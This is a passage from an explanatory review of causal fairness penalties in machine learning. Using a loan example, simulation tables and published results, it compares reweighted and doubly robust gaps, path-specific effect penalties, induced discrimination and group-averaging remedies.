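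In 2013, Toon Calders and colleagues divided people into five strata by propensity score and required the mean gap to be zero in each. Ogura and Takeda explain that this can fail if the strata are too broad, because the groups still differ in their explanatory features within a stratum and closing the gap removes some of the justified difference. If the strata are too narrow, one of them may contain only one group. In their simulations with an 80:20 split between groups, they could not use more than three strata. If a linear model has as many strata as features, the only weights that satisfy every constraint may also be zero.

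The alternative is to reweight the mean gap. Each member of group 1 gets weight 1/b(x) and each member of group 0 gets weight 1/(1 − b(x)), so people who are unusual for their group count more. In the loan example, suppose there are 100 men and 100 women.

| Income | Men | Weight | Weighted men | Women | Weight | Weighted women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 7 | 70 | 60 | 7/6 | 70 |
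| Medium | 30 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Low | 60 | 7/6 | 70 | 10 | 7 | 70 |

After weighting, the men and women have the same incomes. The weighted approval rate is 60% for men and 40% for women, so the reweighted gap is 20 percentage points, while the plain gap is zero. A developer could square the reweighted gap and use it as a penalty with almost no change to the software. Ogura and Takeda instead used a hard constraint that required the reweighted gap to be exactly zero.

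The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) stresses that reweighting depends on good propensity scores. Small scores are a problem because a member of group 1 with a score of 0.02 counts as 50 people, so a handful of unusual individuals can dominate the average. One remedy in the survey is to drop people with very low scores, but then the gap no longer describes everyone. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) warns that too many features, or too many combinations of them, can produce propensity scores of exactly zero or one, which leaves nobody in the other group to compare with. The long lists of features that lenders like to use therefore make the causal comparison harder.

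Ogura and Takeda's second method, the "doubly robust" estimator, also uses the explanatory features to predict what each person's outcome would be in either group. The estimate is right in large samples if either the propensity scores or these predictions are right.

All four measures were tested on 2,000 simulated records for which the true unexplained gap was known. The figures are squared errors, so smaller is better.

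| Simulated case | Plain gap | Gap within strata | Reweighted gap | Doubly robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of people in one group | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Few features | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Features nearly reveal group | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

The plain gap does badly because it includes the explained part of the gap by design, and its error is essentially that part. Before squaring, the error is about 7.0 in the first row and about 10.5 in the last. It rose by half, as did the difference between the groups' explanatory features, which Ogura and Takeda had increased for the last row.

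Reweighting did worse than three crude strata in the last row, which also shows the danger of extreme propensity scores. Even in the first row, the reweighted gap was off by about 2.6, so a developer who forced it to zero would leave a sizeable unexplained gap or create one in the other direction. The strata column isn't strictly comparable, because it averages the squared errors of the separate strata.

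The results on real data were less clear. In the tests on crime rates in 1,994 communities and on 5,855 criminal defendants, neither the strata nor the new methods could be judged better, because nobody knows how much of the gaps between groups is justified. On the Adult data, where men outnumber women two to one, both new methods had a lower loss and a smaller mean gap than three strata did. Ogura and Takeda ran each of these tests only once.

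They also offer a proof that the reweighted constraint gives a lower training loss than the plain one whenever the reweighted gap in the data is smaller than the plain gap. The proof relies on a lemma that the best constrained model has zero loss if the recorded outcomes already have a gap of zero. The lemma holds only for a model that can fit any set of training labels. A linear model with 14 features and 2,000 records cannot do this, so equal group averages don't guarantee that it can predict every outcome perfectly. The conclusion may often be true in practice, but a developer should measure the loss.

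Ogura and Takeda's constraint has another limitation that matters for lenders. Their models are group-blind, and if a blind model uses only explanatory features, its reweighted gap is automatically zero, because the weighted groups have the same features and therefore the same scores. The constraint then does nothing, even if income has absorbed part of the direct effect of sex. It restrains only the features that the developer has left off the explanatory list. The 2020 penalty can detect absorption by listed features, at least when the absorption makes the slope steeper.

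### A lazy way to remove a direct effect

Some causal penalties target a single average, and they can be as indifferent to individuals as the squared gap. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, derived the most accurate predictor whose natural direct effect is zero. Under squared error and with a group-aware model, everyone in group 0 gets an equal increase if there are no confounders. Each person in group 1 gets a reduction in proportion to

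(share of group 0 with the person's features) / (share of group 1 with those features).

In the loan example, men are group 1, and 60% of women and 10% of men have high incomes. A man with a high income therefore loses six times as much as a man with a medium income. Applying the formula to the lender's approval rates, treated as scores, gives these results.

| Income | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after | Men's lead after |
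|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 55.6% | 60% | 64.1% | −8.5 points |
| Medium | 60% | 55.9% | 40% | 44.1% | +11.9 points |
| Low | 40% | 39.3% | 20% | 24.1% | +15.3 points |

The leads in the last column cancel when weighted by women's incomes, so the natural direct effect is zero. But men with low incomes still lead women with low incomes by 15 points, women with high incomes now lead men with high incomes by 8.5, and men with high incomes score slightly lower than men with medium incomes. This happens because high-earning men are rare, so changing their scores adds little to the total error but has a large effect on an average weighted by women's incomes.

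A developer can avoid this by penalising the direct effect at each income level, so that a lead at one level can't offset a deficit at another. The advantage of using the average is that developers can calculate the correction after training, with any kind of model. In simulations with 100 to 1,600 records, Nabi and colleagues' predictors approached the lowest possible error as the data grew. When some of the estimates in the formula were wrong, the constraint still held well, but the error was higher than necessary.

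### What each path costs in accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim penalise several causal effects at once. They divide the features into confounders and mediators (features that group membership may influence). The objective includes a squared term for the direct effect, one for the indirect effect and one for each group's spurious effect. Each term squares the difference between the effect and its target. The target is zero if the developer wants to remove the effect, and otherwise it is the size of the effect in the recorded outcomes.

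Plečko and Bareinboim's objective fixes the permitted effects, so it would penalise the group-aware model in an earlier linear example. That model closed the mean gap by creating a direct effect of −0.10 to offset an indirect effect of +0.10, which would satisfy the squared-gap penalty.

They choose λ by testing each model on separate data. If a statistical test shows that any effect differs from its target, they raise λ, and otherwise they try a smaller one. This saves the developer from guessing, but a test on a small sample often fails to detect a real difference, so the search may settle on a λ that is too small.

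To measure how much removing a path's effect worsens predictions, they train models with every combination of effects removed and compare the losses. The result can depend on which other effects have already been removed, so they average over all six possible orders. These are their results for two datasets, measured by the area under the curve (AUC).

| Data and sensitive attribute | Effect removed | AUC lost | Reduction in mean gap |
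|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | Direct | about 0 | little role in the predictions |
| Reoffending, race | Indirect | 12% | 5% |
| Reoffending, race | Spurious | 6% | 3% |
| Credit card default, sex | Direct | about 0 | about 0 |
| Credit card default, sex | Indirect | 5% | 1.5% |
| Credit card default, sex | Spurious | about 0 | about 0 |

Both datasets had almost no direct effect, so removing it barely worsened the models' predictions. A causal penalty aimed only at direct effects would have left these models nearly unchanged. Most of the gap between groups came through features such as prior offences and financial history, and removing the effects through those features made predictions much worse.

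The results were different for salaries in 2018 US census data. Removing the direct effect of sex reduced the gap substantially while raising the error only slightly, the best trade-off of the three. Removing the indirect effect, through education, work and family status, also reduced the gap but raised the error most.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. The direct-effect results on the other two datasets are an exception, which is easy to check for. Their introductory linear example gives half the correct value for the term that combines the direct and indirect effects, so it should be used with care. The experiments don't depend on this example.

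### Penalties that create new discrimination

A penalty can also give weight to a feature that should have none. Grabowicz and colleagues use the term "induced discrimination" for cases where a model changes a feature's influence because the feature is associated with group membership. Both deleting the group column and applying a fairness method can cause this. For example, a model trained without race may use postcode as a proxy for it.

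The researchers demonstrated the second possibility with synthetic data in which the outcome depended only on one feature, X₂, whose correlation with group was 0.5. Another feature, X₁, had no influence on the outcome, and they raised its correlation with group in steps from 0 to 1. An ordinary model ignored X₁, but a model trained to satisfy demographic parity gave X₁ more influence as the correlation rose. The model used X₁ to offset the gap between groups that X₂ produced, so it could keep relying on X₂ and stay more accurate.

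They tested the constrained "reductions" approach of Agarwal and colleagues, not the squared-gap penalty. But the formula for blind models predicts that the squared-gap penalty would behave the same way, because it shifts scores by propensity, and X₁ affects propensity whenever it correlates with group. Long hair played the same role in the hiring example, and the proxies with negative weights would play it in the synthetic test of Di Stefano and colleagues.

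In a second scenario, the outcome depended on X₁, X₂ and group. The parity method now reduced the influence of X₁ below its true level, which lowered accuracy. Deleting the group column instead raised the influence of X₁ above its true level.

Their own remedy is to train a group-aware model, score each person twice, once as a member of each group, and average the two scores, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. It uses neither a penalty nor propensity scores. In the loan example, the group-aware scores for high incomes are 80% for men and 60% for women, so everyone with a high income gets 70%. People with medium and low incomes get 50% and 30%. These scores match the fair target of Di Stefano and colleagues, and they don't depend on the applicant's group.

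Grabowicz and colleagues tested the method on criminal records, German credit data and the Adult data, repeating each test 10 or 30 times. Most of the rival methods left smaller acceptance-rate gaps, but they had significantly lower accuracy and either used group membership directly or changed the influence of a feature associated with it. The researchers had deliberately worsened the racial bias in the criminal records by deleting 500 African American defendants who did not reoffend, so the size of the differences there is weak evidence of what would happen with ordinary data.

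Averaging weakens the case for the causal penalties because it achieves much the same thing more simply and with no λ to tune. It still needs overlap between the groups. If hardly any men have a certain combination of features, the model's estimate for a man with that combination is partly guesswork, and that estimate makes up half the score of every woman who has the combination.

### Newer variants

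Recent papers extend causal penalties to new settings more often than they compare them with the squared gap. *Causally Fair Node Classification on Non-IID Graph Data* (2025) deals with people connected in a network, where one person's group may influence a neighbour's outcome. Its method simulates outcomes under two values of the sensitive attribute and adds the discrepancy between them, multiplied by λ, to the ordinary loss. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes fairness using partial derivatives, which measure how quickly a prediction responds to a small change along a causal path, and tests the idea on neural networks.

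*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), the closest recent comparison in lending, concerns effort instead of scores. It measures how far rejected borrowers are from approval and finds that women are more often very far from it. It compares a penalty that treats the features as independent with one that accounts for causal links between them. The causal penalty cut the disparity by more than 90% at a weight of only 0.04 and by almost 99% at 0.4, but by slightly less at 0.8. It also reduced predictive performance more than the independent penalty did, lowering AUC and, at larger weights, accuracy.

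Part of such a difference may reflect scale. In the credit-history example, the 2020 causal penalty multiplies the squared distance from its target gap by 7.7, so a given λ has a much stronger effect than it would with the plain squared gap. Comparing penalties at equal λ is therefore unfair, and it would be more useful to compare them at equal remaining disparity.

*Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) combined the causal idea with stricter statistical conditions, training neural networks on simulated data about who sees a job advertisement. One penalty targeted all statistical dependence between the score and the sensitive attribute, while others targeted only the dependence that remained after allowing for exempt features. Petrulionyte and colleagues point out that a penalty on all dependence can reduce accuracy even when the groups' average predictions are already equal.

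The table compares the main options. The methods in the second to fourth rows work either as penalties or as hard constraints.

| Penalty | What it removes | What it can leave | What it needs or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared mean gap | The whole difference in average scores | Different spreads, and direct and indirect effects that cancel | Group labels for training |
| Gap within strata | The average gap among people with similar explanatory features | The explained part of the gap | A sound list of explanatory features, and both groups in every stratum |
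| Reweighted gap | The average gap after matching the groups' explanatory features | The explained part, and opposite gaps that cancel | The same list, and accurate propensity scores that are not close to 0 or 1 |
| Doubly robust gap | The same as the reweighted gap | The same as the reweighted gap | The same list, and either accurate propensity scores or accurate outcome predictions |
| Slope on propensity (the 2020 penalty) | A direct effect that has made the slope steeper | Indirect effects, and a direct effect that opposes them | Fair features, overlap between groups, no hidden common causes, and similar direct effects at the same propensity |
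| Squared effect of each path | The average effect along each chosen path | Permitted effects at their recorded size, and opposite effects that cancel within a path | A causal graph that separates confounders from mediators, and no hidden common causes |
| All statistical dependence | Every difference between the groups' score distributions | Direct and indirect effects that cancel | Enough data to compare whole distributions |
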